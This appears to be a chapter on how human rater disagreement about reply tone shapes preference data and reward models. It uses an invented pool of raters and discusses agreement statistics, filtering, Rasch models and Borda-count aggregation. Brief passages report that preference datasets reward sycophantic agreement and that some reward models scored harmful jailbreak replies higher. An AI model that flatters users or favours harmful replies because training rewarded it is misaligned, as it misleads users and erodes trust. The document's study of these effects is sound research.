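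Recording how strongly raters prefer a response recovers some of the information that a simple vote loses. In the invented example, suppose that a difference of 3 points in liking counts as "better", scored as 2, and a difference of 6 counts as "much better", scored as 3. Strict raters then favor Friendly by 3, middling raters favor Friendly by 2, and tolerant raters favor Effusive by 2. Friendly's average lead over the pool is 0.20 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 − 0.55 × 2 = 0, so Effusive, which won the simple vote by 55 to 45, now ties with Friendly.

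How developers handle divided answers matters as much as the format. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements, and they removed the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

The same filter, applied to panels of three from the invented pool, would remove every panel that included both a tolerant rater and a strict or middling one, because their answers would be at least four points apart. Only the unanimous panels would remain, about 26% of the total. Effusive would win about 65% of those, so the filter would have turned a 55% majority into a 65% one. The filter makes sense if most disagreement comes from mistakes, but if it comes from taste, the filter discards evidence of real differences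 between raters and exaggerates the majority.

Wang and colleagues also left out the option of a tie, to make raters commit to a choice and look harder at small differences. But a rater can truly have no preference between two tones. A rater with a threshold of 7 likes Friendly and Effusive equally, and if forced to choose may decide by length or by which reply came first. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allowed the answer "about the same", participants chose it in 148 of 821 judgements.

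Ten of those participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later. When they had first called a reply much better, they preferred the same reply again in 34 of 46 cases. When they had called it slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they fit the expectation that weak preferences are less stable.

A developer could combine formats by asking raters which reply they prefer and also having them mark any reply whose tone is too much for them. For Friendly and Effusive, this would record both the 55% who prefer Effusive and the 45% who find it overdone. It would take a few extra seconds per pair, and the developer would still see objections to a reply that most raters prefer.

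### What three preference datasets reward

Real datasets differ in several of these choices at once. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta compared three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, to find out whether human raters favour sycophantic replies. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

An LLM judge rated each reply's agreeableness from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). For each pair, the researchers checked whether the reply that raters preferred scored higher than, lower than or the same as the other. Their main measure, the margin, is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher minus the percentage in which it scored lower. A margin of zero means that raters showed no overall leaning toward more or less agreeable replies.

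| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margins are modest, and part of the difference between datasets comes from how often the two replies were equally agreeable. Without those pairs, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The gap between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena also depends on which language model is the judge. The researchers tried two others, and Chatbot Arena had the larger margin with one, while the two datasets were level with the other. Community Alignment had the smallest margin with all three judges.

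Differences among kinds of claim are larger than the overall margins show. For valid factual claims, where agreement is usually right, preferred replies were more agreeable in all three datasets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters tended to favour the reply that agreed with the user (a margin of +23.4 points), while Community Alignment raters very slightly favoured the one that didn't (−2.3). The margin in HH-RLHF was +3.4.

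Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the protocol and the pool of raters help explain the contrast. A Chatbot Arena voter may just pick the reply they like, while the instructions in Community Alignment may lead people to judge with their values in mind. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate either cause, because the datasets also differ in the models that wrote the replies and in their prompts, with personal and moral subjects more common in Community Alignment. Language is a less likely explanation, since the margin was only +0.7 in the English part of Community Alignment. To find out how much the instructions matter, researchers would need to assign raters at random to different instructions and show them the same pairs.

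Agreeableness is also only a proxy for warmth. A dry endorsement of a mistaken belief would score as more agreeable than a warm correction of it. In the invented example, all three replies contain the same information, so a measure of how far they accept a user's claim might not distinguish them. The analysis also left out prompts in which the user made no claim, including many simple requests for facts, where a warm preamble may be most irritating. The results are good evidence that what raters reward varies from one dataset to another, but they don't show in which dataset raters reward warmth most.

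### What guidelines and example replies do

A developer can reduce disagreement by giving raters a written standard to apply. Röttger and colleagues call this *prescriptive* annotation, as opposed to *descriptive* annotation, which asks for raters' own beliefs. To test the difference, they had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate speech.

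Kappa was 0.20 when raters used their personal judgement, 0.15 with only the short definition, and 0.78 with the detailed guidelines. This suggests that telling raters to prefer a "friendly but professional" reply would do little to increase agreement about tone, because they would interpret the phrase according to their own taste. An effective standard would need to be much more specific. It might allow one sentence that acknowledges a feeling the user has expressed, rule out praise for asking a question, and include examples for difficult cases. However, these results are for hate speech, and guidelines may produce less agreement about warmth, which depends on small choices of wording.

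The instructions for *HelpSteer2-Preference* show how a guideline can affect judgements of tone without mentioning tone. Raters had to consider, in order, whether the reply followed instructions, whether it was correct, its formatting and its clarity. If the difference between two replies was a matter of personal preference, they had to choose "slightly better", the weakest option. A strict rater, whose liking for Plain and Effusive differs by 8 points, would have to report a slight preference if the replies differed only in tone. When two replies were otherwise tied, raters had to choose the shorter one. Reassurance adds length, so this rule favours the plainer reply whatever the rater thinks of its tone.

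An LLM judge classified raters' written reasons and found that only 1.4% mentioned friendliness and 0.5% mentioned empathy. This doesn't establish that raters were indifferent to tone, because the instructions had directed their attention elsewhere.

The main objection to detailed guidelines is that they replace the raters' tastes with their author's. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide which belief the guidelines will express, and that this choice can exclude people who had no part in it. Suppose a guideline required raters in the invented pool to choose Friendly. If everyone followed it, agreement would be perfect, but 55% of the raters would still like Effusive more. High agreement under a guideline is evidence that raters understood it, but little evidence about whether users will like the result.

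One argument for guidelines is that any chat model needs some default tone, and a written standard at least lets outsiders see and dispute the choice. Röttger and colleagues advise deciding in advance whether a dataset should survey people's beliefs or apply one of them, since data collected without that decision does neither job well. For tone, a developer could do both, first surveying tastes and then writing a guideline that takes them into account.

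*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators also record which guideline they applied to each item, because this information is usually lost once they choose a label. For tone, such a record would help to distinguish raters who reject the same reply for different reasons. Ana finds the reassurance about San Francisco too warm, while Chloe thinks the question did not call for reassurance, so they would cite different guidelines.

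### Anchoring vignettes

Example replies in a guideline tell raters what answer to give. Survey researchers can instead let people answer as they like and use examples to adjust for how each person uses the scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) describes this method, called *anchoring vignettes*. Respondents rated how much say they had in government, then used the same scale to rate fictional people in short descriptions. Everyone read the same descriptions, so differences in those ratings indicated differences in how people used the scale. Respondents in China had reported more political say than respondents in Mexico, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings.

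To adapt the method to tone, a developer could have every rater say how warm Plain, Friendly and Effusive seem on a scale from 1 to 7, with no correct answers. Raters would then use that scale for new replies. Suppose two raters, Dina and Evan, give these ratings:

| Rater | Plain | Friendly | Effusive | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Evan | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Dina's and Evan's ratings of the new reply are three points apart, but both place it between Friendly and Effusive. If the developer records that position instead of the raw number, the disagreement disappears. If Evan had given the new reply a 2, he would have placed it level with Friendly, and some disagreement would have remained.

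Raters should score the anchors on how warm each reply seems, not on how much they like it. A strict rater gives Effusive a low score for liking because they dislike that much warmth. Treating that score as a quirk of how they use the scale would erase the difference in thresholds that the developer wants to find. Raters should answer a separate question about liking, so that the developer can compare those answers with the adjusted warmth ratings.

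The method assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for the anchors and for new replies, and that they see roughly the same levels of warmth in the anchors. The second assumption is doubtful for tone. Ben, who sees no warmth in a stock phrase, might rate Effusive as less warm than Friendly. The developer would see this reversed order in the data and could tell that Ben and Dina mean different things by warmth. A rater who kept the expected order but saw less difference between the replies would be much harder to detect. Several sets of anchors, on subjects ranging from a bereavement to a spreadsheet, would better indicate whether raters share a scale.

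## Telling strict raters, inconsistent raters and different tastes apart

Dina and Evan rated the same new reply three points apart, and the anchor replies showed that they were only using the scale differently. Most datasets have no anchors, so a developer can't tell why two raters disagree. One rater may be severe and give every reply a low score. Another may answer carelessly, or have no settled preference, and choose differently on another day. The two may also have different tone thresholds. It makes sense to correct for severity and discount careless answers. But users differ in their tone thresholds too, so removing those differences from the data would misrepresent what users want.

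The strict raters in the invented example give Plain the same liking of 1 as everyone else and object only to warmth above their threshold, so they are not severe in this sense.

### What agreement statistics measure

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. In the invented pool, 55% of raters prefer Effusive to Friendly and 45% prefer Friendly, so two raters drawn at random agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. That is about the rate expected if both chose by coin flip, even though each rater would repeat their own answer every time.

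Kappa adjusts raw agreement for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often raters would match if they ignored the replies and answered at random in the same overall proportions. For Friendly against Effusive, it is 50.5%, the same as raw agreement, so kappa is 0. Raw agreement is 68% for each of the other two pairs, because Friendly and Effusive each beat Plain by 80 to 20. Over all three pairs, raw agreement averages 62%. If raters see the two replies in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.24. MultiPref has a kappa of 0.268. Although that is a weighted kappa, the comparison suggests that a value this low can occur without any careless raters.

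In a second hypothetical pool, nobody has a preference between Friendly and Effusive, and each person picks Effusive with a probability of 55%. The vote is still 55 to 45, raw agreement is still 50.5%, and kappa is still 0. These figures don't distinguish people with firm but opposed tastes from people who are guessing.

Kappa also depends on how raters spread their scores. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) examined 371 machine-written and human-written summaries that at least two people had scored from 1 to 7. On factual accuracy, raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, yet the weighted kappa was only 0.50. For coherence, it was 0.31. Most raters gave a lot of 7s, and when most scores are alike, chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa. The same could happen with ratings of tone if nearly all the replies in a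 dataset were mild.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking raters the same question twice separates the two invented pools, because everyone with firm tastes picks the same reply both times, while only 50.5% of the guessers do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%), and slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. All 75 cases began with a preference, and a later answer of "about the same" apparently counted as a change, so some of the other 24 may not have been reversals. If the 75 judgements were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Because they came from only ten people, they may not be independent, and the range may be wider.

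If each rater has a real favourite and picks it with probability q each time, with no ties, the chance of the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. If the raters in the invented pool were this unreliable, Effusive would get 53% of the votes. Agreement between different raters would fall only from 50.5% to 50.2%, even though raters' agreement with their own earlier answers would fall from 100% to 68%.

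If instead everyone in the pool had the same favourite and picked it equally reliably, two different people would agree 68% of the time, as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. Stable differences between people therefore appear as a gap between the rate at which people agree with each other and the rate at which they agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot provide this comparison because participants judged replies to their own queries, so no two of them saw the same pair.

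A careful rater may still change an answer when they like two replies equally. For example, a rater with a tone threshold of 7 has no preference between Friendly and Effusive, and may reverse that choice half the time while reliably preferring both to Plain. No single pair is easy for every rater. Under the rule for liking, a rater with a threshold of about 5.7 is indifferent between Plain and Effusive, even though these two replies are the furthest apart in warmth. A developer should therefore repeat several pairs with different gaps in warmth. Someone who reverses their choice on all of them is probably not paying attention.

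*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds two useful precautions. Its annotators, who rated how similar two responses were, saw repeated pairs in the opposite order, so that a habit of favouring one side of the screen would not look like a consistent opinion. They were highly consistent on these repeats, but similarity depends less on taste than preference does. They also rated some pairs of identical responses, and gave 46 of 48 the top score for similarity. Identical pairs would work just as well for tone, because a rater who finds only one of the two replies much too warm is not reading them carefully.

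### When a consistency filter changes the pool

A developer who measures consistency and then drops the least consistent raters can change which prompts the majority judges harmful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that dropping these raters flipped the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

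Because those raters judged each prompt only once, the filter relies on their ratings of related prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones on the same theme can look inconsistent.

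The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper's appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from everyone, flipped the result for 17 prompts. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. Adding the two counts gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure, but 11 of those flips came from keeping only the less consistent raters. Unless the simulation left out some prompts, about 11% is the safer figure for the filter's effect.

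The more consistent raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Filtering for consistency therefore removed lenient people as well as unreliable ones. A similar link could exist for tone, for example if people who don't mind effusive replies also compare them less carefully. If half of the tolerant raters in the invented pool failed a consistency check and everyone else passed, the share preferring Effusive would drop from 55% to 38%, and Friendly would win. Before filtering, a developer should compare the preferences of raters who pass with those of raters who fail.

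The paper has better evidence of real inconsistency from PRISM, where some participants scored an identical reply more than once. One of them gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference, mostly because the content gave them nothing to prefer. That judgment is doubtful for tone, because a greeting consists almost entirely of tone, and a rater could like it the first time and be tired of it by the third.

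For routine checks, the same researchers suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and that each person rate 15 to 20 repeats in total. That is enough to find people who click at random but too few to rank the rest, since a rate based on 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Consistent answers also don't show what a rater was judging. Ana might reject the "you're not broken" reply every time because she finds it too warm, while Ben might reject it every time because he sees no warmth in it.

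### The many-facet Rasch model

Consistent raters can still be severe, and repeating questions doesn't reveal severity. Estimating it requires a model of how raters produce scores. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, is a common choice. For two neighbouring scores on a rating scale, k − 1 and k, it is:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − item difficulty − severity − category threshold for k

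P(k) is the probability that a rater gives a reply the score k. The four terms on the right are:

- *Quality* is how much of the measured property the reply has, whoever rates it.
- *Item difficulty* belongs to the question. Raters may give high scores for clarity more readily than for friendliness.
- *Severity* belongs to the rater, and makes every high score less likely by the same amount.
- *Category thresholds* belong to the rating scale. Each step, such as from 4 to 5, has its own, and a higher value makes that step harder to reach. They have nothing to do with tone thresholds.

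Suppose two raters score the same reply on the same question. The reply has a quality of 1, and item difficulty and the category threshold are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the odds of the higher score are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. For a strict rater with a severity of 1.5, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

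This is the Bradley-Terry curve with the rater's severity in place of the rival reply's score. Fitting the model means finding the values of all the terms that make the recorded scores most probable. Raters who score replies lower than other people score the same replies get a high severity estimate, and the fitting raises the estimated quality of any reply that only severe raters saw. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one set of category thresholds for all raters, while Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimate a separate set for each rater to detect people who avoid the ends of the scale.

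Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied their version to OpenAI's published ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters gave 6,312 ratings covering accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and language models trained in various ways. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. On raw averages, the top three language models were T5, a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and one trained on human feedback, in that order. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all other sources, including the human writers.

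Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems looked better in the raw scores because lenient raters had scored them. That explanation is hard to accept, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, and a rater who is equally severe towards every system lowers all the scores together without changing the ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also could not estimate a joint model, so they fitted a separate one for each system. Separately fitted Rasch models do not automatically share a zero point, and some of the change in ranking may come from that. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that an adjustment can change a ranking but weak evidence that the new ranking is right.

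The model can also reveal a faulty scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used it to examine how language models rate hate speech. On a question about violence, the language models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (alpha is related to kappa but works with any number of raters). However, the category thresholds were out of order, so the answer options did not work as successive steps on a scale. A question about warmth could fail in the same way if some raters used "extremely warm" as the highest mark and others as a complaint.

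### Severity cancels in a comparison, but a tone threshold does not

A strict rater lowers the scores of both replies in a comparison equally, so strictness does not change which reply the rater prefers. A developer who trains a reward model on comparisons therefore does not need to correct for it.

A tone threshold lowers a rater's liking for warm replies but not for cooler ones, so it doesn't cancel out when replies are compared. Strict raters rank Plain first, Friendly second and Effusive last, while tolerant raters rank them in the opposite order. Adding a constant to a rater's scores can't turn one order into the other.

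Suppose a developer knows nothing about thresholds, collects liking scores for all three replies and corrects them for severity. A simple correction starts by comparing each rater's average with the pool's. The pool's average is about 2.8 and a strict rater's is about −2.3, so strict raters appear 5.1 points too severe, while tolerant raters appear 1.9 points too lenient. If raters differed only in severity, each rater's liking for a reply would equal the pool's average for that reply minus the rater's severity.

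| | Plain | Friendly | Effusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool average | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Strict rater, predicted | −4.1 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Strict rater, actual | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Strict rater, residual | +5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 |
| Tolerant rater, predicted | 2.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Tolerant rater, actual | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Tolerant rater, residual | −1.9 | −0.7 | +2.6 |

The residual is the actual figure minus the prediction. A developer who assumes that raters differ only in severity has to treat the residual as error, though in this example it comes entirely from taste. The Rasch model uses log-odds instead of points of liking, but it also assumes that a rater's severity is constant.

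The error matters most when the developer acts on it, for example by dropping the strict raters as outliers. That would raise the average for Effusive from 3.5 to 6.1 and the average for Friendly from 3.8 to 5.0, which would change the winner. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest the milder step of flagging the raters in the top and bottom 2.5% for severity and giving them further training. Training is reasonable for a rater who has misread the instructions, but it would only teach someone with a low tone threshold to report a taste they don't have.

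The estimate also depends on which replies a rater saw. A strict rater would look average after judging only plain replies, but 10.5 points more severe than average after judging only effusive ones. Rasch measurement requires *invariance*, which means the scale should work the same way whichever raters and replies are involved.

### Finding taste in what the model fails to explain

Sachdeva and Boudol explain that in the Rasch tradition a poor fit is information about the raters, the questions or the property being measured, not a reason to adjust the model until it fits. A common check uses the standardised residual, which is the gap between the actual and predicted score divided by the amount of variation the model expects. If the squares of a rater's standardised residuals average about 1, the rater is roughly as unpredictable as the model assumes. A much larger average is called *misfit*.

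Careless raters and raters with unusual tastes can both have high misfit, so high misfit alone is no reason to exclude a rater. The pattern of their residuals helps to tell them apart. Raters who prefer plain replies score them higher than predicted and effusive replies lower, and would do so again if asked. A careless rater's residuals are unrelated to warmth and change when the rater scores the same replies again. Developers who have warmth ratings for each reply can plot residuals against warmth, or add a term to the model that lets a rater's severity vary with warmth. Sachdeva and Boudol check their language models in a similar way, testing whether severity depends on which group a hateful comment targets.

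Developers can also look for groups of like-minded raters without deciding in advance what divides them. In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten people each judge whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. Alpha was only 0.389, and individual raters called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist. From those figures alone, the raters might seem to differ only in how readily they called a comment racist.

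Cucco and colleagues fitted a model that allows for more than one scale of racism. It assigns each rater to the scale that best fits their answers and separately estimates the rater's severity as a cut-off, meaning how high on that scale a comment has to be before the rater calls it racist. They found two groups, of six and four raters, whose scales had a correlation of 0.60. Both groups included raters with high and low cut-offs (from −0.09 to 2.03 in one and from −0.12 to 1.68 in the other), so the groups were not divided by severity. They tended to disagree about comments that mixed political opinion with possible hostility.

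Ten raters are too few to establish how many such groups exist in a wider population. Cucco and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats every answer as genuine, so careless answers could distort the groups. The method would easily separate strict from tolerant raters in the invented tone example, since their likings for the three replies have a correlation of −0.93. The contrast would be weaker with real replies, because these also differ in accuracy and usefulness, on which both types would mostly agree. If thresholds vary smoothly from person to person, any clusters would only be convenient divisions of a continuous range.

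### How much overlap the design needs

All these methods depend on different people judging the same replies. If five raters score one batch and five others score another, low scores in the second batch could mean worse replies or more severe raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend about three to five raters per reply and enough shared replies to connect every group of raters to the others.

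In *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations. In their simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people reached a reliability of more than 70%, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. The teams differed in both size and diversity, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the higher reliability.

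Detecting a minority taste takes more raters than estimating severity does. Strict raters make up 20% of the invented pool, so if four people judged each reply, 41% of replies would have no strict rater (0.8⁴). With ten people per reply, this falls to 11%. The surest solution is to have every rater judge every item, as in the PluriHarms dataset, but its 15,000 ratings covered only 150 prompts.

A mixed design yields more information from the same number of judgements. If 100 raters made 150 judgements each, they could all use 30 on a shared set and 20 on repeats, leaving 100 each for other replies. With four raters per reply, those would cover another 2,500 replies. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol used, has a similar structure. It contains about 50,000 comments, including 70 reference comments that were each rated by more than 200 people. For tone, the shared set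 should range from plain to effusive replies on several subjects. Without effusive replies, the ratings might not show how much strict and tolerant raters differ.

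## How a reward model turns divided judgements into one score

Before training a reward model, a developer chooses which of the collected judgements to use. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns those judgements into one score per reply. Both steps affect how much influence raters with a low tone threshold have, although the first can look like routine data cleaning.

### What developers do to the labels before training

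The cheapest approach is to pay one rater to judge each pair. In the invented example, if a developer collected many pairs like Friendly and Effusive and drew a new rater for each, Effusive would win about 55% of them. Strict raters would still supply 20% of the labels, but the dataset would not show that raters disagreed, because each pair would have only one label.

Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority's choice. A majority of three raters drawn at random from the invented pool would choose Effusive over Friendly 57% of the time, close to the original 55%. Strict raters lose much more influence in comparisons with Plain. They alone prefer Plain to the warmer replies, and they form a majority on only 10% of three-person panels and 6% of five-person panels.

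*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some sociodemographic groups. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) concerns the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, so it is closer to the problem of thresholds. It offers the hypothesis that reward models may lose minority judgements in the same way as majority voting. It also acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could mean either that their thresholds differ or that someone misread the post.

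A developer can also discard pairs on which raters disagree. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes several such filters used for the original release of that dataset. Three raters scored each reply, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. As with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the researchers kept only the three closest judgements and dropped the roughly 10% of pairs in which those were still more than two points apart. The company that supplied the raters also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Together, these filters removed about half of all judgements. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because of clearer guidelines.

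These filters would tend to discard strict raters' judgements. Suppose three tolerant raters, one middling rater and one strict rater gave Effusive scores of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1. The three closest scores are the 5s, so the pair would stay in the dataset as if every rater had given Effusive a 5. Removing people who often disagree with other raters would affect strict raters even more. Averaged over the three pairs, a strict rater agrees with a randomly drawn rater 28% of the time, compared with 68% for a middling rater and 72% for a tolerant one. Without the strict raters, Effusive's lead over Friendly would grow from 55–45 to 69–31.

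Filtering makes sense because noisy labels make it harder for a model to learn what deserves a high score. Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit because they recognised that some differences come from individual preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule for a later dataset of more than 40,000 pairs because they thought wide disagreement meant a task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important.

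*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that uses two reward models to determine which labels to keep and which to flip. Human checkers agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones, so most of the flips probably corrected mistakes. However, a reward model that had learned the majority's taste would also treat a strict rater's choice of Plain as a mistake, and most human checkers from the same pool of raters would approve the flip.

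The remaining option is to keep every label. A developer can treat each judgement as a separate training example, or combine them into a *soft label*, such as 0.55 for Effusive over Friendly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses soft labels with MultiPref, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. A soft label shows how the raters split but not how strongly they felt, because "clearly better" and "slightly better" each count as one vote. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), soft labels have improved predictions in several settings, but a single hard label per item is still more common.

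The table shows what a reward model would learn from if the developer applied each method to the invented pool.

| Method | Labels for Effusive over Friendly | Labels for Plain over either warmer reply |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 55% | 20% |
| Every label kept | 55% | 20% |
| Majority of three raters | 57% | 10% |
| Only pairs on which three raters agree | 65% | 1.5% |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | 0% |

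Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how the level of agreement in training data affects a reward model. They trained four models, each on 2,000 comparisons of short summaries. The first used comparisons with the highest agreement available, the second used those with the lowest, the third used a set that matched the range of agreement in the full dataset, and the fourth used a random set. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

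The models also differed in how well their scores matched experts' ratings. For factual consistency, the high-agreement model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.35 for the full-range model. For coherence, the full-range model did better, at 0.54 compared with 0.35. Gooding and Mansoor list tone among the qualities that are harder to label, but they did not measure it. They also attribute low agreement mainly to the two summaries being close in quality, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that people disagree on because their tastes differ.

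### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even if the developer keeps every label, the reward model has no information about who gave each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*. The term covers anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions they followed or a momentary lapse of attention.

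Preference data usually omits the reason for a choice too, as when Ana and Ben reject the same reply on different grounds. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that raters may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model learns only which reply they preferred. They analysed reward models trained on HH-RLHF and found that the models' decisions depended partly on supportive framing, so manner can influence a score even when nobody has asked raters about it.

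Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same dataset to show how hidden context can affect a reward model. Some HH-RLHF raters chose the more helpful reply, while others chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested them on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, the model trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%, a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for. A developer who mixed labels from raters with different instructions about tone could get a similar compromise.

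Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved a theorem about what the compromise will be. With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their *Borda count*, which is the probability that a random rater prefers the reply to one drawn at random from the same set. The counts for the invented example follow from the pairwise votes, with each reply's comparison with itself counted as one half:

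- Effusive: (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.617
- Friendly: (0.50 + 0.45 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.583
- Plain: (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.300

If every pair appears equally often and the developer keeps every label, the fitted scores are about 1.46 for Effusive, 1.31 for Friendly and 0 for Plain. Only the differences between scores matter, so Plain can be set at 0. Training on the majority choices of three-person panels would give about 2.29, 2.03 and 0, which keeps the same order but widens the gap between Plain and the other two.

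*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short version of the proof, which uses the fact that training stops when no change to a score would reduce the penalty. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted chance of winning against every other reply. If its average predicted win rate is below its actual one, a higher score reduces the penalty, and if the prediction is too high, a lower score does. At the best fit, the two averages are therefore equal for every reply. For Effusive, the fitted scores predict a 54% win rate against Friendly and 81% against Plain. Including the half for its comparison with itself, the average is 0.617, which is its Borda count. A reply with a higher score also has a higher average predicted win rate, so scores and Borda counts rank the replies in the same order.

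The separate predictions are slightly wrong, since the actual win rates are 55% and 80%. No set of three scores can reproduce all three votes exactly.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any reply any score. A real reward model is a neural network that is trained on few comparisons for each prompt and has to generalise. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem in a small simulation, with options whose value ran from 0 to 1. For options at 0.8 or above, a hidden coin flip either doubled the value or reduced it to zero, so the average stayed the same. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average. This supports the theorem, but options on a single scale are far simpler than a chat model's replies.

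A reply's Borda count also depends on the other replies in the set. Suppose the developer adds a Mild reply with a warmth of 3, so every rater's liking for it is 3. Friendly beats Mild by 80 to 20, but Effusive beats Mild by only 55 to 45 because middling raters find Effusive too warm. With four replies, Friendly's count is 0.638 and Effusive's is 0.600, so Friendly moves into first place even though the raters' tastes haven't changed.

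This result fits a tendency that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes. Borda favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Majority voting can remove this tendency. If the developer first labelled each pair with the whole pool's majority choice, Effusive would win all three of its contests and stay ahead of Friendly. Training on such labels follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

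Developers rarely consider tone when choosing the set of replies. They usually sample replies from language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that the number of near-copies can change the scores. A model that produced many mildly warm replies could therefore affect how the reward model ranks Friendly and Effusive, even if raters judged every pair carefully.

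### Why average liking gives a different winner

Among the original three replies, Friendly has the highest average liking, at 3.8 compared with 3.5 for Effusive. Bradley-Terry training still ranks Effusive first because each comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much.

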